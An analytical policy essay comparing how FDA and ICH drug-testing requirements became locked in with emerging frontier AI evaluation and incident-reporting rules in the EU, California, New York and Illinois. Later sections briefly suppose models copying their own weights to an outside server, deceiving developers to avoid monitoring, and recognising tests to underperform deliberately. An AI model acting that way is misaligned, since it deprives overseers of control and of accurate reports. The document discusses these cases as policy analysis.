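Agencies use direct final rules for changes that they expect nobody to oppose. The FDA's rule would replace "animal tests" and similar terms in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", but it has not taken effect. The FDA is accepting comments until 7 December 2026, and will withdraw the rule and start the ordinary procedure if it receives a significant objection, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026). The FDA (2026) said in its announcement that the rule does not prohibit animal studies or change evidentiary standards, so sponsors would still need evidence as strong as before.

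Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) argues that the wording still matters because sponsors and reviewers work from the regulations, which still mentioned animal studies nearly four years after Congress changed the statute. The group also points out that a later administration could reverse the rule. A further bill would make that harder. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), would give the health secretary one year to update the regulations. The Senate passed one version in December 2025 and the House passed another in July 2026, so as of late September they still had to agree on a text.

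The old statute probably explains little of the reliance on animal studies. FDA staff have analysed the non-animal evidence that sponsors submitted over 15 years, most of them before the law changed. Nearly all of the methods were computer models (49%) or laboratory tests on cells and tissue (44%). The agency already accepted laboratory tests in place of animal tests for eye irritation and skin allergy. Practice was also slow to change after the statute did, since the FDA took three years to propose dropping a particular long study.

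The ICH caused only part of that delay. The FDA could have reworded its own regulations in 2023 without affecting any other regulator, and members of Congress pressed it to explain why it hadn't.

### The six-month monkey study

The FDA's roadmap began with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to one target in the body, such as a molecule that drives inflammation. Many don't attach to the equivalent target in rats or dogs. S6, the ICH guideline on medicines made by biotechnology, recommends testing only in species where the medicine is active, because a study in any other species could be falsely reassuring. For many antibodies, monkeys are the only suitable species.

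The 1997 text of S6 described six-month animal studies as generally appropriate for medicines that patients take long term, though shorter or longer studies had sometimes supported an approval. In a 2011 addendum, ICH members agreed that six months was enough because longer studies had rarely changed how a medicine was developed. M3, the guideline on the timing of nonclinical studies, leaves the choice of studies for biotechnology medicines to S6 but covers when sponsors need the results. In general, an animal study should last at least as long as the trial it supports, up to a maximum. A sponsor planning a year-long phase 3 trial of an arthritis antibody would therefore normally finish the six-month monkey study first.

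Under the FDA's draft guidance *Monoclonal Antibodies* (December 2025), this sponsor could stop dosing at three months. It would add a weight-of-evidence assessment explaining why a longer study is unnecessary, based on what is known about the target, laboratory tests and, where useful, non-animal methods. For some antibodies, the sponsor could run only a brief monkey study or none. The draft covers only antibodies with a single target and excludes those that carry another drug, according to *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing* (Hayes, 2025). RAPS's *Stakeholders ask FDA to expand guidance* reports that commenters told the FDA the approach would suit more kinds of medicine.

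Most of what the FDA proposes here needs no new technology. Usually, a shorter monkey study and a written argument would replace a longer monkey study. The proposal also has some basis in ICH guidelines. S6 has acknowledged shorter studies since 1997, and ICH members agreed in S9 that three months of animal dosing can be enough for approval of drugs for advanced cancer. Yet according to FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a progress report, developers of antibodies for other diseases ran six-month studies for decades. S6 left companies some room for judgment that they seldom used, as E6 did for the monitoring of clinical trials.

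In the same report, the FDA says that a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys and that one monkey now costs up to $50,000. That comes to as much as $7.2 million per programme. The agency cites a 2009 article and a cost calculator on the website of Emulate, a company that sells organ chips, so the figures may be out of date or too high. They also cover the whole programme, while the draft would remove only part of it. Assuming the six-month study used 40 of the 144 monkeys, those animals would cost up to $2 million.

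The FDA estimates that developing an antibody costs $650–750 million, so all 144 monkeys account for about 1% of the total. A small company may still badly need the money, but a large one won't risk a late approval in Europe to save $2 million. By the earlier estimate, a day's delay in all markets costs $400,000 in profit, or $146 million over a year. If a refusal delayed the medicine by one year, but only in the refusing regulator's market, a sponsor dealing with three regulators would have to be about 98.7% sure that each would accept the shorter study for the saving to justify the risk.

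A waiver from only one regulator could even increase the number of monkeys used. If a sponsor runs a three-month study for the FDA and a European reviewer then asks for six months, the sponsor has to start again with new animals. The two studies together use more monkeys than a single six-month study would have.

### What Europe, Japan and China still ask for

S6 remains the agreed ICH text, and European, Japanese and Chinese regulators are all ICH members. For a sponsor planning an antibody programme in those markets, the written recommendation is still six-month animal studies for drugs intended for long-term use. S6 allows the sponsor to argue for less testing, but there is no local equivalent of the FDA's draft to cite.

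*Addressing the Regulatory Reality of Replacing In Vivo Models in Drug Development*, a BioSpace opinion article by Xiaoxia Li, gives the most direct description of practice. Li writes that the EMA still requires animal testing for most antibody programmes, that the Chinese and Japanese regulators require animal data for all of them, and that sponsors may have to run redundant studies as a result. She is a toxicologist at WuXi AppTec, a contract laboratory that runs animal studies for sponsors, and she wrote before the FDA published its draft. Her claim is about animal data in general, and the FDA still wants some for most antibodies too, so the regulators may differ only over three months of dosing.

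European law is another example of a statute doing little when reviewers' expectations don't change. Since 2010, an EU directive has barred researchers from using animals where the law recognises another method that would give the result. As written, this is stricter than anything Congress has passed on animal testing, but it had little effect on the six-month monkey study because that study had no recognised substitute.

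The FDA acknowledges the strictest-regulator effect in its progress report, writing that even the most progressive guidance from one agency has "limited impact" because developers still have to satisfy the most conservative regulator in their target markets. The passage partly promotes an international workshop that the FDA had held, but the admission is notable in a report about the agency's own achievements. I know of no clearer statement of the problem by a regulator.

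When the American industry association PhRMA commented on the FDA's draft for cancer medicines, it asked the agency to harmonise its use of weight-of-evidence assessments with the ICH, so that one approach would satisfy several regulators. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*, reports that PhRMA also wanted the FDA's own review divisions to apply the guidance consistently. Industry groups routinely ask for harmonisation, so the request is only modest evidence of lock-in. PhRMA's more informative point was that sponsors usually draft their nonclinical plans years before the clinical milestones they support, and find them hard to revise once trials are under way. Many medicines that reach regulators over the next few years will therefore follow plans that predate the FDA's drafts.

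Sponsors also have to guess whether the policy will last. Marty Makary was FDA commissioner when the agency published its validation draft in March 2026. By September Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that Sara Brenner will replace him. The votes in both chambers of Congress suggest that support for the policy doesn't depend on one commissioner. Still, a company planning a study for 2029 might prefer the kind that every regulator accepts.

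### What sponsors have done so far

Nobody has published figures on how many sponsors have dropped the six-month monkey study. The FDA forecasts that its antibody guidance will save hundreds of monkeys a year. It plans to build a system to track animal use across drug programmes, but did not have one when it published its progress report in April 2026.

The available numbers mostly reflect interest in new methods. An FDA programme that qualifies new drug-development tools accepted eight submissions during its pilot phase and had more than 16 active by early 2026. A liver chip had reached the last stages of qualification. In September the agency published a database with 25 examples of non-animal methods from its public review files. These figures show that companies are willing to send the FDA new kinds of evidence, but those companies may still run the usual animal studies as well.

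The FDA has encouraged sponsors to submit non-animal data in parallel with animal data, which was one aim of the roadmap. Hogan Lovells' *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout* likewise suggests that sponsors consider submitting animal studies alongside the new methods, to help the agency judge how reliable the methods are. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, and regulators did much the same in the trial run for the rat-study waiver, but sponsors have to do more work during the transition.

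The progress report overstates what was achieved in the first year. The FDA lists the use of weight-of-evidence assessments in place of long cancer studies, a change ICH members had agreed on in 2022. It also lists an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials, which doesn't replace an animal study. The FDA also says that changing the reagents used to detect bacterial toxins will save more than a million horseshoe crabs each year. By its own figure, that is the entire annual harvest, so every manufacturer would have to switch.

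### Are non-animal methods ready?

The FDA begins its case for change by noting that more than 90% of medicines that appear safe in animals are never approved. This is weaker evidence against animal testing than it sounds, because many of those medicines fail because they don't work, which toxicity studies aren't designed to predict. The figure also leaves out compounds that companies abandoned because animals fell ill, and some of those would have harmed people.

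A better argument comes from TGN1412, an antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose. When six healthy volunteers in London received it in 2006, all of them began having a violent immune reaction within minutes, and it led to organ failure. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys, so testing more monkeys or testing them for longer would not have revealed the danger.

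The FDA adds that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But the title of the article it cites on the case (Vessillier et al., 2015) describes the whole-blood version of these tests as "poorly predictive" for TGN1412. Results depend heavily on how a laboratory sets up the test, which is one reason regulators want each method validated for a particular use. The case also concerns a reaction to the first dose, so it offers little evidence on whether tests on cells could detect damage that builds up over months.

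Sceptics and the FDA largely agree about long-term damage. The agency acknowledges that validated alternatives exist for skin allergy and for impurities that damage genes, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing foetus. Yiting Lei of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the FDA's programme, list much the same gaps in a review described by Craven (2026) in *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*. Li gives the example of a standard S7A test in which technicians watch how a medicine changes an animal's behaviour over time, which no test in cells can do. Even the more advanced methods have practical problems. In 2025, FDA scientists working with Emulate described difficulties in measuring common signs of liver injury on a liver chip.

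The American College of Laboratory Animal Medicine, whose members are veterinarians working with research animals, supports shortening or replacing some three-month animal studies. But it wants non-animal methods to remain a supplement for now, and it calls animal studies essential wherever scientific uncertainty could endanger the first patients. Rise for Animals objects that this is a double standard, because new methods have to be validated and animal tests never were.

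The objection is historically fair, and the FDA's draft on validation doesn't remove the imbalance. *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* (Eglovitch, 2026) sets out the draft's four principles. A sponsor has to define the decision that the method will inform, explain the method's relevance to human biology, show that it gives reliable results, and show that it is good enough for that decision. According to Hogan Lovells, a new method should also characterise the risk at least as well as any established one. The established method is often an animal study, so a better test could look worse whenever its results differed from those in animals.

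In its progress report, the FDA describes the draft as making human-based methods "the new regulatory default". That seems to conflict with a September rule that leaves the standard of evidence unchanged. The draft also doesn't name any method as acceptable, since the Federal Register notice (2026) says the draft isn't meant to address specific methods. FDA staff have rejected non-animal data because sponsors didn't make clear what the method was for or left gaps in the evidence. The four principles should help sponsors avoid those mistakes, but they don't guarantee acceptance.

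One way to resolve the dispute is to judge new methods by what happens to patients. The laboratory-animal veterinarians asked the FDA for a clear way to do this. The approach would work far better for reactions that appear within days, as with TGN1412, than for cancers or birth defects, where regulators would have to wait years for the data or could not ethically collect it.

This dispute matters more for the FDA's long-term goal of making animal studies the exception than for the antibody draft. To shorten a monkey study from six months to three, the agency mainly has to know what the last three months usually add. The cancer draft goes further, and RAPS's *FDA oncology draft guidance aims to reduce animal testing* (2026) reports that sponsors could in some cases replace even a three-month monkey study with a weight-of-evidence assessment.

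### How other regulators have responded

No major regulator has publicly opposed the FDA's plans, and several are moving in the same direction. In July 2025, officials from the EMA, Japan, Germany and Australia attended the FDA's workshop on reducing animal testing. The EMA has since begun a pilot in which companies can share data from non-animal methods, according to RAPS's *EMA launches data sharing pilot to gain confidence in NAMs*. The pilot gives European reviewers experience with the methods, but doesn't commit them to dropping any study.

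On 1 October 2026, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities, or ICMRA (2026), called on companies and regulators to adopt alternatives to animal testing wherever possible and as soon as possible. It noted that most regions already see no scientific need for animal studies of generics and biosimilars, and suggested that similar reasoning could extend to medicines that are active in animals. It also saw an opportunity to revise ICH guidelines or write new ones that explain what regulators expect from non-animal methods. But it wanted progress in steps, and described a complete end to animal use in general toxicity, reproductive and cancer studies as a long-term goal.

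The coalition's members have thus pointed back to the ICH as the place to make the change. Regulators may think that separate national reforms would achieve little, or they may simply want to check each other's scientific judgment.

Revising S6 on this point could take much less time than the ten years S1B took. Companies and regulators already have results for many antibodies that were given to monkeys for both shorter and longer periods. They could check how often the six-month study revealed a harm that the shorter one had missed, without waiting for new studies. They would need to be careful, because the early analyses of rat studies gave more favorable results than the later trial run did. But the question is simpler here, since both studies use the same species and measure the same things.

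So far, the episode looks most like one regulator leading the others, with lock-in probably delaying the benefits. The FDA proposed a lower requirement without a crisis or a dispute with its partners, so regulators were less constrained than Dagron's "extremely difficult" suggests. It is too early to say that lock-in is ending, because that depends on sponsors, and a year is short for medicines that take up to nine years to develop. The FDA may also deserve less credit for leading. European authorities had dropped the rabbit fever test on their own, and some of the recent convergence might have happened without the FDA.

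The FDA's planned tracking system could help settle whether S6 locks companies in, if it records where else each sponsor intends to sell its antibody. It would be strong evidence of lock-in if sponsors that plan to sell only in America stopped animal tests at three months while those that also plan to sell in Europe and Japan continued to six. If global sponsors also stop at three months before ICH members revise S6, and other regulators approve their medicines, the guideline was easier to depart from than most companies assumed.

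## Which of these mechanisms operate in AI evaluation and reporting

If the FDA drops a test, sponsors may still run it because another regulator can refuse to approve the medicine without it. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a regulator's approval before an advanced AI model is released, so AI developers don't face that threat. Other causes of lock-in are partly present, and governments are now trying to make their evaluation and reporting rules more alike.

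### The rules that governments are trying to align

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators may check whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw without help. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models run many of these tests themselves and sometimes let government institutes or private groups run others.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on these developers. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply by other appropriate means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The institute also reproduces the part on severe risks, as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under this chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, which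 sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Before releasing a model, it must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It then reports the results to the Commission's AI Office.

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The table compares the code with the text in *California SB 53* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

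| Subject | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced models; the AI Act presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety framework | Developer sends it to the AI Office and reassesses it at least yearly | Large developer publishes it and reviews it at least yearly |
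| Report on a new model | Due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale; the most capable models generally need an update every six months | Due on the developer's website by the time of release |
| Outside testing | Generally required | Large developer describes how far it used outside testers |
| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

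New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

International efforts are looser. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima process, in which developers answer the same questions about how they manage risks. In 2024 the British and American AI institutes agreed to build a common approach to testing, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and by the end of that year they had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The paper argues that companies would prefer some harmonisation between institutes, much as drug companies did between regulators.

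On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools. However, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents.

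The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. An earlier Canadian list had six countries and ten companies and was open to additions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. This criticism has some basis in the text, since developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

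### Releasing a model without a permit

Under the EU code, a developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to reply to its model report. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In California, the developer publishes its report and releases the model. In both places the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using thresholds from its own framework.

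Regulators can still act after release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer with the heavier duties.

An AI developer that replaces a usual test with a new one risks an argument with a regulator, and perhaps a fine, but it can sell the model in the meantime. A drug sponsor that leaves out a rat study can lose a year or more of sales. AI developers therefore probably have more freedom than drug sponsors to change their tests, though this is inferred from the rules, not from evidence of what developers have done.

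China comes closer to requiring a permit. Providers of generative AI services for the Chinese public generally have to register them and complete a security assessment before launch. The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots there, so these rules have little effect on how they test their models.

Illinois has added the most demanding requirement of any American state, a yearly audit. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says the law forces the largest companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. That probably overstates the law by making it sound like a permit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

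Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a real permit by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). It is one of three major federal proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, so a developer could need both federal approval and an audit under Illinois law.

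If the EU and other large markets also began to approve models, developers would face the same strictest-regulator effect as drug sponsors.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several writers have asked whether AI should have an approval system like the one for medicines. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew lessons for AI from the FDA's oversight. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval for frontier models, but lists several things governments should do first.

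Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell are more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. They think this approach could suit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically.

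One of their reasons is that an AI product is hard to define. A medicine remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer can train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power. The EU code addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment before the developer releases a change that could undermine the previous assessment. An approval system would need a similar rule, and regulators in different countries could disagree about which changes were large enough to need new approval.

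Another reason is that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell add that many companies may share responsibility for one AI product, and that harm from a model can spread beyond its users. A bad medicine usually hurts the person who takes it, but a model that helps with a cyberattack can hurt people who have never used it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before relying on approval.

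This work mainly concerns whether one government should approve models. Much less has been written about what happens when several governments agree on the tests, and writing on frontier AI seems to rarely use the ICH as a comparison. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024) cites an article on ICH reform but is about AI in medicine. The comparison of lock-in mechanisms here is therefore mostly inferred from the drug record and the text of the AI rules, with little scholarship to check it against.

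### Which markets a developer can skip

A company that develops a new medicine can rarely ignore the United States, Europe and Japan. An AI developer has somewhat more choice. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment there unpredictable. A developer that withholds a model from a market loses the customers there, but it can still sell the same model elsewhere and may enter that market later without retraining the model.

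California is harder to leave, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and SB 53 covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A company could not avoid this duty just by refusing to sell to Californians.

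The strictest-regulator effect applies to any evaluation or audit that a developer can't limit to one market. If Illinois requires an audit of how a company manages risks, the company will have been audited even if California doesn't require it. Reporting deadlines have a similar effect. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, California usually allows 15 days, and the EU code allows only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer covered by all three needs staff who can meet the shortest deadline.

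The effect is weaker for the reports themselves. A developer can include a section in its European report and omit it from its Californian one, much as a vaccine manufacturer can test different batches in different ways. The work behind a report usually costs more than writing it.

### Running a test again

A developer can keep a model's files and test the same model again years later, which a laboratory cannot do with the animals from a finished study. A two-year rat study can take four years to complete, but evaluators can repeat many AI evaluations in days because a computer can set and score the tasks automatically. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most risks and methods, even when evaluators have to design the test and analyse the results.

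The speed doesn't necessarily make a developer more willing to leave a test out. Suppose three regulators could each block a model until they received an evaluation that costs $1 million and takes a month. If a month's delay in all three markets would cost $50 million, and each regulator accepts the omission with probability *p*, leaving the test out pays only when

*p*³ × $1 million > (1 − *p*) × $50 million

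The developer would need to be about 98% sure of each regulator. The figures are invented, but they suggest that with approval regimes in several countries, developers would keep running tests they considered useless. Each unnecessary test would waste a month, compared with years for the rat study.

The speed of AI evaluation helps more when regulators want to replace a test. Evaluators could run the old and new tests on the same stored models and compare the results within weeks. For the two-year rat study, regulators needed more than seven years to collect assessments and wait for the results.

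Such a comparison would show them only how the two tests differ. To find out which one better predicts real harm, they would need evidence from outside the test, and nobody wants to get it by waiting for a catastrophe. The EU code calls for developers to document how test conditions differ from real use, which helps but doesn't show which test predicts harm better. Researchers had the same difficulty with rat studies, which they could not readily check against cancers in patients.

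Some AI evaluations are also slow. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so they have to recruit participants and give them time to work. Outside evaluators often receive too little time, information or access to the model to do a thorough job. An independent group may be unable to repeat an evaluation that the developer could repeat in days.

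### Who controls the common text

The ICH's members have to agree before they change a guideline. AI has no equivalent organisation, and different bodies control most of the current texts. The Commission controls the EU code, each American state controls its own law, and the OECD runs the G7's reporting framework, so one government can revise its text without asking the others.

The Commission's drafting process also gave companies less formal power than the ICH does. In the ICH, industry members of a working group must agree to the first draft. For the Commission's code, independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter for nine months and took comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. AI developers could not veto the draft, but they could refuse to sign the finished code, as Meta did in July 2025. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI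 Office, to apply the code consistently, according to a Commission page quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

The American texts have become more alike, even without a common owner, because lawmakers copied them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York passed its own bill in June 2025, but lawmakers later replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A sentence about the law's purpose in the amended version, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's almost word for word, with "and" in place of "but".

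Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. The state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's copying of California looks like harmonisation, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. New York may have done it to spare developers a second set of rules, or because companies and the governor wanted a milder law. Illinois added its yearly audit about three months after New York's amendments, so a state could still require more. The laws are too new to tell whether a state can safely require less.

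A federal rule could connect the state laws more closely. All three let developers meet certain state duties by following a qualifying federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this applies to incident reporting, and the federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress later weakened them below that level, the state would have to stop recognizing them. Developers could therefore follow one federal standard in place of parts of three state laws, without the states having to accept every later change to it.

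International standards could also serve as a common text. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate such standards into their frameworks, and signatories of the EU code may be able to rely on standards that cover its provisions. A standard from ISO and IEC, two private bodies made up of national members, could spread through such references much as ICH guidelines spread through national law.

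ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years, although their committees can start sooner, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The paper compares groups of countries that could write AI standards together. It rates a small group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group low on responsiveness and high on legitimacy. The ICH's history fits this fairly well. Its small founding group could agree on rules more easily than its 25 members can now, but countries outside the group objected to following standards they had not helped to write.

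### One framework for several governments

The rules let developers reuse their reports. In California, a developer can include the required information in a system card, the document many companies already publish with a new model. Under the EU code, a developer can refer to reports it has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating them.

A shared layout for safety frameworks is also developing. The evaluation group METR (2025) offers a free template whose headings largely follow the EU code. In another version of the template, METR says that developers can change the example wording and that the code doesn't prescribe it. The template also draws on the G7's principles, so a company that uses it could have much of what it needs for more than one set of rules.

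There is less evidence that companies write one framework for every government. Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether they can reuse existing frameworks in New York, which suggests that lawyers expect developers to try. But in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law, SB 53, and kept its older voluntary policy. A company may prefer two documents because SB 53 penalises it for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which is a good reason to keep more ambitious promises in a separate document.

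Incident reports are further from a common format because governments haven't agreed on what an incident is. Suppose a model copies its own weights, the numbers that determine how it works, to an outside server, and nobody gets hurt. Under the EU code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. In California, unauthorised copying of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer might still have to report the copying if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

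Now suppose the model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but staff stop it before it does any harm. California's 15-day deadline could apply. In the EU this would probably be a near miss, which can require an updated model report but not an incident report. Adding up the official reports from both places would therefore combine counts of different things.

In 1994, ICH members agreed on what makes a drug reaction serious and unexpected. If governments agreed on a similar definition for AI incidents, they could save developers work and make reports comparable. The definition would also become harder to change once companies had built software around it, as happened with the second version of E2B. For now, AI incident reporting suffers more from confusion over definitions than from rules that are hard to change.

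### When a poor shared test does more harm

Drug regulators can keep a poor test for years while the biology it measures stays much the same, but AI models change much faster. An evaluation standard revised every five years could stay unchanged through ten of the EU code's six-monthly reports, and a developer might release many models in that time. Even modest lock-in could therefore leave regulators using a test designed for much weaker models.

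Shared AI tests can become less reliable with use, because questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. Unlike a rat in a drug study, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and the code requires developers to guard against models that do this and deliberately perform badly. The public repository in the Paris Call would help smaller countries run the same tests, but the tests could become unreliable sooner if governments put the questions themselves in it.

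The code mostly avoids naming fixed tests. Under it, evaluations should be "at least state-of-the-art", so developers should adopt better methods without waiting for the Commission to revise the code. This resembles S11, under which regulators can change the tests they ask for in children's medicines without amending the guideline. The code also shares S11's weakness that companies may treat an example as a rule. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation, and developers could easily come to treat that as the normal allowance, even for a test that needs longer.

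People outside government already use the code to judge developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) measures eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the code's requirement to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Such comparisons could extend the code's standards to companies that never signed it. They could also make developers reluctant to use a better method if it would lower their score.

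Older tests have a further advantage under the code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on suitable tests and it knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The developer therefore needs scores for both models on the same tests. It can run new tests on its own stored models, but it may not be able to run them on another company's.

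The comparison also stops working when a test becomes too easy. If the reference model gets 97% on a test and the other 3% of questions contain mistakes, a much more capable model might also get 97%. The code requires up-to-date tests and a margin for error to prevent this, but both depend heavily on the developer's judgment.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. With so few, governments could bring nearly all of them together to agree on a new test, but those companies also hold most of the evidence. The code defines best practice as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best. The state of the art has to go beyond that, but regulators will struggle to recognise it if they depend on the same companies for information. Drug companies had similar influence when they chose which compounds to use in the tests on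 engineered mice.

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how unsettled the evaluations still are. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Agreement between a developer and an outside reviewer therefore isn't enough to make their methods a lasting standard. Unanimous agreement about case 122 likewise did not make that rat study unnecessary.

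METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A standard public report could have given regulators too favourable a picture, even if every government had accepted it.

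## How harmonised AI requirements could be kept revisable

Governments have agreed on few common AI requirements, so they can still choose which ones to harmonise and how those can be revised later. The ICH's history suggests seven design choices that would help keep the requirements revisable. Each has drawbacks, and existing AI rules partly include some of them.

### Common words before common tests

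Governments could harmonise definitions and report fields first and leave test methods for later. Shared fields let regulators pool their reports, and adding a code to a list is easy, as MedDRA's twice-yearly updates show. A shared test is much harder to drop because of the strictest-regulator effect.

California and New York have already done this for incidents. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* define a critical safety incident the same way and require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The states kept different deadlines, so they could share a form without agreeing on how urgent a report is.

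The drawback of a shared definition is that any mistake in it spreads. Both definitions can miss a case where a model copies its own weights to an outside server but hurts no one. If the states widen the definition after five years, their new figures will not be comparable with the old ones.

Governments can catch some mistakes by trying out a form before they require it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft EU template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked for volunteers to test the template. The assessments become mandatory on 2 December 2027, which leaves more than ten months after comments close to make corrections.

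Governments that harmonise testing could agree on the question and accept any method that answers it equally well. A rule might require developers to find out whether a model could help someone with no hacking experience break into a hospital's network. They could use automated tasks, a study of volunteers or a method not yet invented. This would avoid the problem with the two-year rat study, where sponsors had to predict its results before they could replace it.

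The EU code leaves room for alternative methods in places. In the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute, a developer may depart from the listed security measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives. According to the code's introduction, more efficient methods with equal or better safety results should be considered for wider adoption.

Developers that reject the code altogether have less freedom in practice. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing those measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A drug sponsor that departs from a guideline is in much the same position.

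California leaves the choice of test method almost entirely to developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore replace a test whenever it likes, but outsiders may be unable to compare its results with other developers' results. Regulators could make results easier to compare by publishing one acceptable method and saying how they will judge whether another is as good.

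### Collecting evidence for a replacement

Before regulators can replace an old test with a new one, they need results from both on the same models. In the rat-study revision, companies were slow to volunteer because they gained little by it. AI developers have their own reason to hesitate, since an experimental test might suggest that a model already on sale is more dangerous than officially reported.

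Regulators could promise, much as the FDA did in the rat-study trial run, not to penalise a developer over such a result if it made its earlier report in good faith. The promise shouldn't excuse a developer from dealing with a real danger, so some developers would still prefer not to know. Regulators would also give up some evidence they could have used in enforcement.

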